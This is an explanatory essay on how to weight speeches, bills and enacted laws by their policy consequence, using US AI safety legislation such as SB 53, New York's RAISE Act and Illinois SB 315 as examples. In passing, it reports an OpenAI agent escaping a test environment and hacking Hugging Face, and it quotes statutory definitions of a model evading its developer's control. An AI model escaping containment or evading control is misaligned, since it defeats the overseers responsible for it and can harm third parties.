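# Weighting introduced bills, enacted laws and speeches by their policy consequence

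## What legislatures produce and why the pieces cannot be counted alike

Legislatures produce speeches, hearings, bills, votes, statutes and budget lines. Researchers often count these items to measure how much a government is doing about a problem, because counting is easy and anyone can check the result. But the items differ enormously in what they change. Researchers usually deal with this by weighting, which means giving each item a number for the size of its effect and adding up those numbers instead of the items. The choice between counting and weighting matters a good deal for artificial intelligence, since US statehouses had more than 1,500 AI bills before them in 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

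On 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders issued a press statement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announcing a "forthcoming" federal bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human capabilities) and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. California's SB 53, by contrast, became law on 29 September 2025. According to the archive copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that trains one of the largest AI models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a loss of control of the model that kills or injures someone. If a large developer fails to report, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

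The press statement concerns a far more drastic policy, but it did not require any company to do anything. Both items are attention signals, or recorded acts that show a government taking up an issue, and a simple tally of AI policy activity counts each of them once.

### From speech to enforcement

In rough order of legal force, the signals run as follows.

| Signal | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
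| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor speech | Nothing | Any act by anyone, including the speaker's own later vote |
| Press statement | Nothing | Any act by anyone; the bill it describes may not exist yet |
| Hearing | Witnesses to appear and answer, if the committee uses a subpoena | A change in how a company works |
| Introduced bill | Nothing outside the legislature | A vote, or even a hearing |
| Committee action | Nothing outside the legislature, though it can advance or bury the bill | Anything from the companies the bill would regulate |
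| Passage by one chamber | Nothing outside the legislature | The other chamber's agreement |
| Passage by both chambers | The governor or president to sign, veto or let the deadline run | Compliance, while the bill is not yet law |
| Veto | The end of the bill, unless legislators override it | Anything from the companies the bill would have regulated |
| Signature | The duties in the text, from the dates in the text | Staff and money to check on those duties, unless the text supplies them |
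| Agency rule | Detailed conduct, inside the limits of the statute | Anything the statute does not authorise |
| Appropriation | Public money to go to a stated purpose | Conduct by private companies |
| Enforcement action | One named party to pay, stop or comply | Other parties, except by example |

A statute passes through most of these stages and can produce a separate item at each one. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, passed the state Senate on 21 May 2026 and cleared both chambers on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July. A researcher who logs events instead of bills therefore records at least three entries for one law.

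A proposal that has not advanced far can just as easily be counted more than once. On the day Sanders's office called the superintelligence ban forthcoming, the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported it as already introduced. Three weeks later, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a proposal that included a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) reported prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. By November, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the proposal existed as two companion bills, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, both in committee.

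Sanders then gave a speech on the Senate floor. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) dated it to Wednesday, 2 December, while Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, dated it to Tuesday, so software that matches news reports by date could easily log two speeches. Even a careful researcher would count one statement, two bills and one speech, and a developer could ignore all four signals without breaking any law. Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation in the Congress that starts in January, which will raise the count again.

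Legal force also varies within a single statute, so coding SB 53 simply as "enacted" hides differences among its provisions. Its section on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, becomes operative only if the legislature appropriates money for it. The law also requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to the large ones.

Legal force is only a loose guide to importance. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against an attempt at preemption, a federal override of state law on the same subject, according to a later statement from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. A count of new laws would omit this vote. Yet SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the vote may have mattered more to AI developers than most of the AI laws that states passed that year. A vetoed bill, such as California's SB 1047 of 2024, can also have more influence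 than its legal status suggests.

### Attention, output and outcome

People use counts of legislation to measure at least three things. Attention is what lawmakers spend their time on, output is the set of rules that exist, and outcome is the change in how companies and agencies behave. A count that is about right for attention can be badly wrong for output and outcome.

Illinois shows how far apart they can be. Its 2025–26 General Assembly had at least five bills on frontier AI:

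- SB 315, which became law.
- SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), with almost the same title as SB 315. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, the day after passing SB 315.
- HB 4799, a House bill that the Illinois General Assembly lists under the same short title, with a very similar synopsis. The House referred it to the Rules Committee in February 2026.
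- SB 3261, which added a child-protection plan and an outside auditor, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*.
- SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

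Five is a fair measure of the attention Illinois legislators gave the subject, since they kept returning to it, but their output was one act. The outcome is harder to quantify, though for 2026 it is probably close to zero. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the act enters into force. Under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor start only in 2028, although companies may prepare early. SB 3444 causes a different problem, because the raw count adds one for it even though it would have reduced developers' exposure to lawsuits.

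Counts of legislative output can also contain double entries. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment repealed the first version and replaced it with a new article (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), so a count of enactments would include two laws for one set of duties.

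Counts are an imperfect measure even of attention. On 21 July 2026 Senator Mark Warner gave a floor speech on AI and his office issued a press release about it, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), so one act produced two signals. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2025), the official record of a hearing on the White House's AI plan, lists fifteen senators present. A speech that Sanders gave in February 2026, preserved in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), took up the time of one speaker and whoever was in the chamber. If attention means time spent, the hearing should probably count for more than the speech.

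### Policy consequence

Most people want a weight to measure policy consequence, meaning the difference a signal makes to what regulated parties or public bodies do, compared with what they would have done without it. SB 53 shows why the comparison matters. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but according to the statute's own findings, the major developers were already doing this voluntarily. For those companies, the immediate consequence of the duty is smaller than its text suggests. Its main effect may be to prevent them from stopping and to make them liable if they depart from what they published.

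Nobody can observe what a company would have done under a law that does not exist, so every weight for policy consequence is an estimate, and sensible people can disagree widely about it. The best argument for raw counts is that everyone at least gets the same number.

### Catastrophic risk and frontier developers

State laws give "catastrophic risk" a narrow meaning, and the wording is almost identical in California, New York and Illinois. The risk must be foreseeable and material. A frontier developer's work on or use of a frontier model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of these things:

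- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere, and risk from lawful federal government activity.

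SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives it as 50 or more people or at least $1 billion. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The single-incident condition probably matters more than either number. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal $2 billion in small amounts would fall outside the definition unless someone could tie the losses to one incident. Most AI bills deal with subjects such as chatbots or hiring software, where the harms fall far short of this definition.

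Two bills "on frontier AI" can cover quite different sets of companies. The states now define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's original act instead covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The superintelligence ban in Congress would set its pause at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, according to Landes.

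### Neglectedness

Neglectedness is how little work and money a problem already receives. Grant-makers and others who choose between problems use it to judge how much an extra unit of effort would add. They expect diminishing returns because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities.

A common simplification is that total benefit grows with the logarithm of the effort already in place, G, so the next unit of effort is worth roughly 1/G. An analyst who counts the five Illinois bills as five units of existing governance would value the next unit at 1/5, while a colleague who counts only the enacted law would value it at 1. The first analyst overstates existing governance by a factor of five and so makes further work look a fifth as valuable as it is. A funder comparing AI governance with, say, pandemic preparedness might move money because of that error.

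The logarithm is an assumption that could be wrong early on. New York's law makes an office in the Department of Financial Services responsible for incident reports, and charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. Someone who can analyse such reports may do more good after that office exists than before. In that case, existing governance raises the value of the next unit, and overstating how much governance exists makes further work look more valuable than it is.

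### The raw count as a weighted sum

Number the signals 1 to n and give each a weight, w₁, w₂ and so on. The weighted total is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The raw count is the special case in which every weight is one, so W = n. A researcher who does not choose weights is therefore using equal ones. Counting only enacted laws is another special case, with a weight of one for each law and zero for everything else. Weights can also be fractions or negative numbers, and a negative weight is one way to handle a bill like SB 3444.

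The total also equals n times the average weight, so a raw count tracks consequence over time only if the average stays level. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite estimates from the National Conference of State Legislatures of 86 state bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025, nearly seven times as many. If the average bill in 2025 mattered a seventh as much as the average bill in 2023, total consequence did not grow. If a few of the later bills became strong statutes, it may have grown much more than sevenfold. No one can test the charge that a count "overstates" governance without first specifying how much each item is assumed to matter. A reader who treats each of the 589 bills as a law like SB 53 will get far too high a total, but one who treats each as a typical introduced bill could get a total that is too low.

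Adding weights together assumes that each signal's effect is independent of the rest, which is not true of the state frontier laws. Illinois became the third state to adopt one on the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and a developer that already publishes a framework for California can presumably use much the same document in New York and Illinois. New York mainly adds a tighter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours against California's 15 days, and fines that rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has the same deadline and fines, and also requires an independent audit. If California had repealed SB 53 first, the other two laws would each deserve a larger weight, even if their texts were unchanged.

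## Speeches, press statements and symbolic bills

Lawmakers put a great deal of work into speeches and bills that compel nobody to do anything. The usual explanation is that the audience for them sits outside the legislature. The political scientist David Mayhew, in *Congress* (1974), assumed that members of the US Congress want above all to win re-election, and asked how they would then spend their days. He arrived at three activities:

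- Advertising spreads the member's name and a pleasant image, with little or no content about issues. A press release that congratulates a local student on winning an art contest is an example.
- Credit claiming tries to persuade voters that the member personally caused something good, such as a grant to the town's fire department.
- Position taking is a public statement on a subject voters may care about. Wikisum's *Mayhew*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, describes it as staking out a popular position more than changing policy.

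Most statements about AI risk are position taking. As soon as a senator calls for a ban on some technology, she pleases the people who want one, whether or not her bill ever gets a vote.

Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a law or a speech could calm a worried public by showing that someone was in charge, while organised interests went on getting most of what they wanted. If he was right, a symbolic act can have a negative policy consequence, because people who feel reassured stop pressing for anything stronger.

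Frances Lee's *Insecure Majorities* (2016) added a motive that belongs to parties more than to individual members. When either party could win control of Congress at the next election, both gain from votes that show clearly how they differ. Leaders therefore put forward message bills that their opponents are sure to reject, because the rejection itself can show that difference.

The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 fits this description only loosely. Its sponsors sat with the minority in both chambers, so they could not bring it to a vote. But they were not repeating an established party line. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and he may have wanted to create a position for others to join. Nobody can tell a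 sponsor's intention from the text of a bill, except in easy cases such as commemorative bills, which scholars who score lawmakers' effectiveness already discount.

### What voters reward

If voters rewarded lawmakers in proportion to results, a count of lawmakers' announcements might track results fairly well. In *The Impression of Influence*, Grimmer, Westwood and Messing (2013) tested whether voters do this for government spending. In one experiment, they recruited 1,001 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant received either one email or one a day for five days. The emails appeared to come from the participant's own member of the House and announced money for local fire departments. The researchers also varied the sums, making each large award 100 times the matching small one.

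| | Small awards | Large awards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One email | $15,000 | $1.5 million |
| Five emails | $176,000 in total | $17.6 million in total |

The day after the last email, the researchers asked participants to rate their representative, including on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. People who read about five small awards gave ratings 5.63 points higher than people who read about one large award (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 10.17), although the five awards totaled less than an eighth as much money. Multiplying the money by 100 while keeping the number of emails the same added only 1.6 points for one email and 1.8 for five, and neither difference was statistically significant.

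Lawmakers can gain nearly as much credit for requesting money, or planning to request it, as for securing it. In a survey of 2,020 people, Grimmer and colleagues showed most participants a news story in which one of their senators had secured, had requested or planned to request road funding. The stories raised the senators' thermometer scores by an average of 5.5 points over a control group. Scores were only 0.19 points higher when the senator had secured the funding than when the senator had requested it or planned to. Participants understood the difference, since those who read that the senator had secured the funding were 11.3 percentage points more likely to expect it to arrive.

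Voters do pay some attention to scale. When the same respondents read about an unnamed representative's grant for local police, the average rating rose from 43.2 for a $10,000 grant to 53.7 for a grant of about $1.4 million, then stayed flat up to $10 million.

These results give a lawmaker good reason to announce one achievement five times, and a raw count would then record all five announcements. Announcements have also become easier to send. According to *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), members once depended on a limited supply of press releases and on media interest. *Credit Claiming* (2025), which draws on six years of congressional social media posts and newsletters, raises the possibility that effective and ineffective members claim credit at similar rates. If so, neither voters nor researchers could learn much from the number of messages about who gets things done.

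The experiments deal with grants, though, and few people object to grants for things like fire engines. Direct evidence on position taking would be more useful for AI. Hurley (2002), in *David Mayhew's Congress*, observed that Mayhew's book had prompted much research on advertising and credit claiming, while his idea of position taking had a subtler influence. One of the spending experiments comes closer to testing position taking because it included divisive projects. Announcing money for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, raised a fictitious representative's approval among liberals by 52.8 percentage points, while announcing money for a gun range lowered it by 23.4, so a statement on a contested subject can evidently lower the speaker's approval.

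### Cheap and costly signals

The argument for giving speeches almost no weight is that they are what economists call cheap talk, statements a speaker can make without giving anything up or committing to anything. A senator who means to fight for an AI bill can give the same speech as one who will soon forget it, so the speech doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The road-funding experiment strengthens this argument, because a politician who gets nearly full credit for planning to request money has less reason to request it.

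Defenders of a larger weight can point out that some statements are difficult or risky to make. Committee time is scarce, and the minority party cannot schedule hearings alone. A member who breaks with their own party risks losing allies. In September 2026 the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who leads a Senate subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI for details of an incident in which one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Courtney Rozen reported for Reuters. Hawley belongs to the party of a president who supports rapid AI development, and his letter asks a named company for specific information, so it probably deserves more weight than a speech its whole audience already agrees with. But several other lawmakers had sent OpenAI similar requests in the preceding weeks, which reduces how much his letter could add.

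A speaker's record also helps in weighting a speech. Someone who has repeated a position for years would be more embarrassed to drop it than someone who adopted it in the week of a scandal. Common Dreams, for example, calls Sanders one of the few members of Congress who have consistently warned about AI.

The other defence is that laws begin as talk. Even a failed bill may supply text that becomes law elsewhere. This suggests a simple formula for the weight of a statement:

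w = d + Δp × L

Here d is any direct effect, such as a company changing its conduct to avoid regulation, L is the weight of the law under discussion, and Δp is how much the statement raises the chance that the law passes. If a speech raises that chance by a tenth of a percentage point and has no direct effect, it should get a thousandth of the law's weight. At that rate, 2,000 speeches would get the combined weight of two such laws. This total assumes that every speech adds separately to the chance of passage, but the two-thousandth speech on a subject surely adds less than the first.

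### Friction between hearings, laws and budgets

Estimating Δp requires some idea of how talk leads to law. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) begins with the history of Social Security, the US public pension system. Between major reforms in 1939 and 1950, Congress made only two very minor adjustments to it. Throughout that period, presidents urged reform, committees held hearings, and members introduced bills, including 54 in 1941 and 17 in 1943. The 1950 law then expanded old-age and survivors' benefits by 77%. A researcher counting bills in the early 1940s would have seen attention fall by two-thirds while policy barely changed, and would have learned nothing about the size of the 1950 expansion.

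Jones and colleagues attribute this pattern to friction. Every step towards a law needs the agreement of more people, so existing policy survives most pressure to change it. When pressure overcomes this friction, the change tends to be large. Later stages of policymaking should therefore show long calm periods and sudden jumps, while earlier stages should adjust more smoothly.

To test this, they calculated yearly percentage changes in measures such as the number of hearings or laws on each of 19 topics, then pooled the results. They summarised each pool by its kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most changes are tiny and a few are enormous. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the changes' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and the fourth power gives extreme changes the most influence on the result.

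A normal distribution, the bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 of 100 budget lines stay the same, one rises by 10% and one falls by 10%, the kurtosis of the changes is 50. It would still be 50 if the two lines had moved by 20%, because kurtosis measures how uneven the changes are, not how big they are overall.

| Series | Kurtosis | Slope for increases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *New York Times* stories on politics | 10.18 | 0.885 |
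| Senate hearings | 28.42 | 0.647 |
| House hearings | 29.28 | 0.575 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 | 0.507 |
| Statutes | 23.81 | 0.448 |
| Federal money spent | 59.55 | different curve |
| Legal authority to spend, by programme area | 85.29 | different curve |

Budgets change by far the most abruptly, as the theory predicts. But the kurtosis values for hearings and statutes are the reverse of the predicted order. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a few extreme values can distort kurtosis, so they also fitted a curve to the increases in each series. The slope of the curve, shown in the last column without its minus sign, measures how quickly large increases become rare. At these slopes, the number of remaining cases falls by about 59% for newspaper stories with each further 100 percentage points of growth, but by only 36% for statutes.

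On that measure, news coverage is the smoothest, followed by hearings, executive orders and then statutes, as expected. But the two columns use different data. The researchers calculated kurtosis from each topic's share of the whole agenda, and the slopes from the number of items on each topic. The gap between hearings and statutes is much less secure than the gap between budgets and everything else.

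Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found more friction further along the policy cycle in each country, which strengthens the general finding. Researchers still disagree about how to measure friction. Some use L-kurtosis, a statistic related to kurtosis that equals 0.123 for a normal distribution, according to *Explaining Punctuations*. Workman and Thomas (2024) report ample debate over whether L-kurtosis fits the features of the data that the theory describes.

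This evidence supports a low average weight for talk, since most talk meets resistance, but it does not show what the weight should be. The statute series counts every law as one, which is the problem weights are supposed to correct. The data do not link individual hearings to the laws they may have produced, as an estimate of Δp would require. Jones and colleagues also warn that bandwagons, in which lawmakers copy one another, can create the same sudden jumps.

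The findings are most useful on timing. A surge of talk will most likely lead to very little policy change, with some chance of a great deal. Any fixed weight for speeches relative to laws will therefore be wrong in most years, even if it is right over several decades.

### Counting talk about AI

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of its annual AI Index, counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023 and more than ninefold since 2016. That is still only about 25 mentions per country. The count predates the AI hacking incidents of 2026, so it probably understates how much attention legislators now give AI.

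A search for "AI" also finds mentions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the state laws define it. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) notes that AI policy now extends beyond regulation to government investment in computing infrastructure, data and talent. At a House roundtable in April 2026, one member raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effects on the climate, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office.

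*What Washington Says About AGI* gives a narrower count. It lists roughly 20 members of Congress, under 4% of the 535 voting members, as taking artificial general intelligence seriously, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Sanders, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and the Democratic representative Bill Foster are on the list and also talk about safety. The list also includes the Republican representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, who worry about losing an AI race to China. Their belief in very powerful AI could lead them to oppose new limits on developers, so counting all 20 as supporters of catastrophic-risk policy could be wrong about some of them.

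Narrow searches can also miss relevant statements. A researcher who sorted hearings by title would put the House hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead" under foreign policy. It was meant to be a routine session on competition with China, according to the blogger Zvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, but Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opened it by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army" beyond human control. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* records Representative Jill Tokuda asking what would happen if a state lost control of its own AI systems. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

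By September 2026 lawmakers were talking about AI much more, and their statements were harder to interpret. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, found lawmakers of both parties floating proposals about two months before national elections. Rozen reported that in one week that month, Senator Patty Murray was among the Democrats calling for new AI rules, and the House was in recess. Alarming incidents and an approaching election would each produce more statements. Because the two coincided, it is impossible to tell from the count alone which members had changed their minds and which wanted voters to hear them.

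### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories led or represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page text asks each company to do the following:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
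- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and to see that problems are fixed;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the whole arrangement.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reported that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A scale of legal force would therefore give it zero weight, the same as a press statement.

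That may be too low. Illinois's frontier law requires an independent audit only from 2028. If a company hires an auditor in 2027 because it signed the accord, the accord will have changed its conduct sooner than the statute did. Some of the promises, such as the board committee, are also easy to check. An executive who signed in front of the president and five rivals would look bad if an accident revealed that the company had not hired an auditor.

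However, a company can honour the text with little effort. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so a company could choose a lenient evaluator. As with SB 53, part of the text may only describe existing practice, since AI developers already test their own models and publish safety assessments.

The executives who attended without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, offer a rough comparison. If Google appoints an outside auditor and a board committee over the next year and Microsoft does not, the accord may have made the difference. This would be weak evidence, because the companies that signed may have been the ones that already planned to take these steps.

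Later effects could raise or lower the weight. The text leaves open whether its measures will become laws or regulations, and if they do, it might serve as a first draft. But lawmakers could also cite it as a reason to wait, and the public reassurance Edelman described would then have taken the place of a binding rule. A small positive weight seems the best guess for now, but it will need a large revision once the companies have either named their auditors or failed to.

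An executive order of the same day has legal force within the government. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and calls for a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. On its own, this doesn't change any AI company's conduct, but it could distort keyword counts. A search of federal documents for "artificial intelligence" might show a collapse in attention after September 2026, while a count that treats "super intelligence" as a sign of concern about catastrophic risk would show an enormous rise.

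## Weighting bills by stage and by judged importance

Bills are easier to weight than speeches because official records show how far each bill got. Journalists and historians also record which bills they thought mattered. Political scientists have turned both kinds of information into numbers, though mostly to answer questions about lawmakers and parties. Some of these numbers change for reasons unrelated to policy consequence, which makes them unreliable as ready-made weights for AI bills.

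### The Legislative Effectiveness Score

The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman designed the Legislative Effectiveness Score to show how good each member of Congress is at moving their own bills towards law. The current version, in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology*, follows every public bill through five stages:

- introduction;
- action in committee, such as a hearing;
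- action beyond committee, such as a floor debate;
- passage by the chamber where the bill began;
- becoming law.

Each bill also belongs to one of three classes. A commemorative bill, such as one that renames a building, has a weight of 1. A substantive bill has a weight of 5, and a "substantive and significant" bill has a weight of 10. For any one stage, let C, S and SS be the numbers of a member's bills in the three classes that reached it. The member's share of that stage is

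share = (C + 5S + 10SS) ÷ (the same sum for all members of the chamber)

The score adds up the member's five shares and rescales the total by N, the number of members:

LES = (N ÷ 5) × (introduction share + committee share + beyond-committee share + passage share + law share)

The shares for each stage add up to 1 across the chamber, so the factor N ÷ 5 makes the average score 1. Since 2021, members have also received credit when a large part of their text becomes law inside another member's bill.

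Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2024) applied the same formula to 97 state chambers in *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, coding about 1.8 million bills from 1987 to 2018. A state version matters for AI because the states have passed the frontier AI laws.

### How much more a law counts than a bill

The formula sets weights for the three classes, but the weight of each of the five stages depends entirely on how many bills reach it.

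Suppose members of a chamber introduce 1,000 bills, all substantive. Committees act on 200 of them, 120 reach the floor, 100 pass and 20 become law. With only one class of bill, the weights of 5 cancel out, and N ÷ 5 multiplies every bill's credit equally, so both can be ignored here. Each stage then has one unit of credit, split equally among the bills that reach it.

| Stage | Bills that reach it | Credit for this stage | Total credit if the bill stops here | Compared with a bill that is only introduced |
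| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Action in committee | 200 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 6 |
| Action beyond committee | 120 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 | 14 |
| Passage by the chamber | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0243 | 24 |
| Law | 20 | 0.05 | 0.0743 | 74 |

A bill that becomes law therefore earns about 74 times the credit of one that is only introduced. With everything else held the same, the last column converts 1,500 introduced bills, roughly the number of AI bills before US state legislatures in 2026, into an equivalent number of laws.

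| Bills that become law | Credit for each law | Compared with an introduced bill | 1,500 introduced bills equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2243 | 224 | 7 laws |
| 20 | 0.0743 | 74 | 20 laws |
| 40 | 0.0493 | 49 | 30 laws |
| 100 | 0.0343 | 34 | 44 laws |

If a governor who used to sign all 100 bills starts to veto 80 of them, the credit for each surviving law more than doubles, even though its requirements haven't changed.

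Weighting by rarity suits Volden and Wiseman's purpose. Getting a bill signed is more of an achievement when governors sign few, so it is better evidence of the sponsor's skill. But the rarity of laws does not indicate how much a company must do to comply with one. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that the method cannot show whether the laws are effective.

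The scores also can't show whether governance is growing, because each stage has one unit of credit whether five bills reach it or 500. A chamber's total is therefore the same in every term. Bucchianeri and colleagues warn against directly comparing a Virginia legislator's score from the 1990s with a Tennessee legislator's from 2018. For the same reason, identical AI laws could earn different credit in California and Illinois if one legislature passed more laws overall.

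A researcher could avoid this problem by fixing the ratio, for example by counting every law as 74 introduced bills in every state and year. The choice of ratio would often make little difference. Four of the five Illinois bills on frontier AI failed. If those four earned credit only for introduction, the group would be worth 1.05 laws at a ratio of 74 and 1.12 at a ratio of 34, both far below the raw count of five. But the ratio matters a great deal for 1,500 bills, which could be worth anything from 7 to 44 laws in the example.

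Fixed ratios would still leave several gaps. The score has no separate stage for passage by the second chamber, so a vetoed bill like SB 1047 gets the same credit as one that passed its first chamber and then died, about a third of the credit for a law in the example. Legislators get no credit for speeches or for blocking someone else's proposal, so the Senate's 99–1 vote against preempting state AI laws would add nothing to anyone's score. Volden and Wiseman note in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate* (2018) that senators known for obstruction score poorly despite their influence. No bill can have a negative weight, so Illinois's liability shield, SB 3444, adds to its sponsor's total just as a safety bill would.

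### Sorting bills into classes

The three classes are supposed to bring in the importance of a bill's content. For Congress, the test of significance relies mainly on Congressional Quarterly (CQ), a publisher that covers Congress in detail, and it has changed twice:

- For bills from 1973 to early 2015, researchers looked for an article about the bill in CQ's annual almanac.
- For the next three Congresses, they required at least two mentions in stories in CQ's magazine.
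- Since 2021, a bill has also qualified if the voter-information group Project Vote Smart chose it for a key vote, or if CQ's House fact sheets discussed it.

Researchers classify a bill as commemorative if it provides for a renaming, a commemoration, relief for a named individual or something similar. They classify all other bills as substantive, along with any apparently commemorative bill that passed the significance test.

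Under these rules, the Senate version of the superintelligence ban would count for 10 instead of 5 at introduction if two stories in CQ's magazine mentioned it, even though the bill never left committee.

The classes are also broad. Volden and Wiseman counted 69,398 Senate bills from 1973 to 2015, of which 4,989 were commemorative and 4,596 were substantive and significant. The remaining 86% all had a class weight of 5. A federal copy of California's SB 53 and a bill requiring a short report on chatbots could easily both fall in that class.

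A bill's stage also tends to affect its credit more than its class does. If one commemorative bill in the worked example became law, it would earn about seven times the credit of a significant bill that was only introduced. This makes sense for comparing two sponsors' records, but it is an odd way to compare individual bills, since it ranks the renaming of a post office above a serious proposal that might shape later laws.

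State legislatures have no equivalent of CQ, so Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman used local newspapers to identify important bills, reasoning that bills with a large effect on a state are more likely to make the news. Their *Supplemental Appendix for Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* (2023) names the Orange County Register for California and Springfield's State Journal-Register for Illinois. They used software to search the newspapers' articles for bill numbers and excluded any article that mentioned ten or more bills, because papers sometimes print lists of everything scheduled for a hearing.

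Assistants checked the software by reading newspapers from North Carolina, Texas and Virginia and marking the significant bills. The software found 2,328 of the 3,209 bills they marked, or 73%, and marked another 1,159 that they had not. Of all the bills that either method marked, the two agreed on only 53%. Some of the disagreement came from the assistants' mistakes, and some from articles that described a bill without giving its number. The software could miss articles about New York's frontier AI law for the second reason, since reporters can call it the RAISE Act instead of giving its number.

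### Lists of landmark laws

Other researchers have rated only the laws that passed. David Mayhew compiled the standard list for *Divided We Govern* (1991). He looked for innovative laws that were consequential, or were expected to be when they passed. His first sweep used reviews of each session of Congress that journalists wrote at the time. His second used histories of particular policy areas, whose authors knew what had happened since.

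Mayhew found that, from 1947 to 1990, Congress did not pass many more landmark laws when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers. He was testing the common belief that divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers, produces gridlock.

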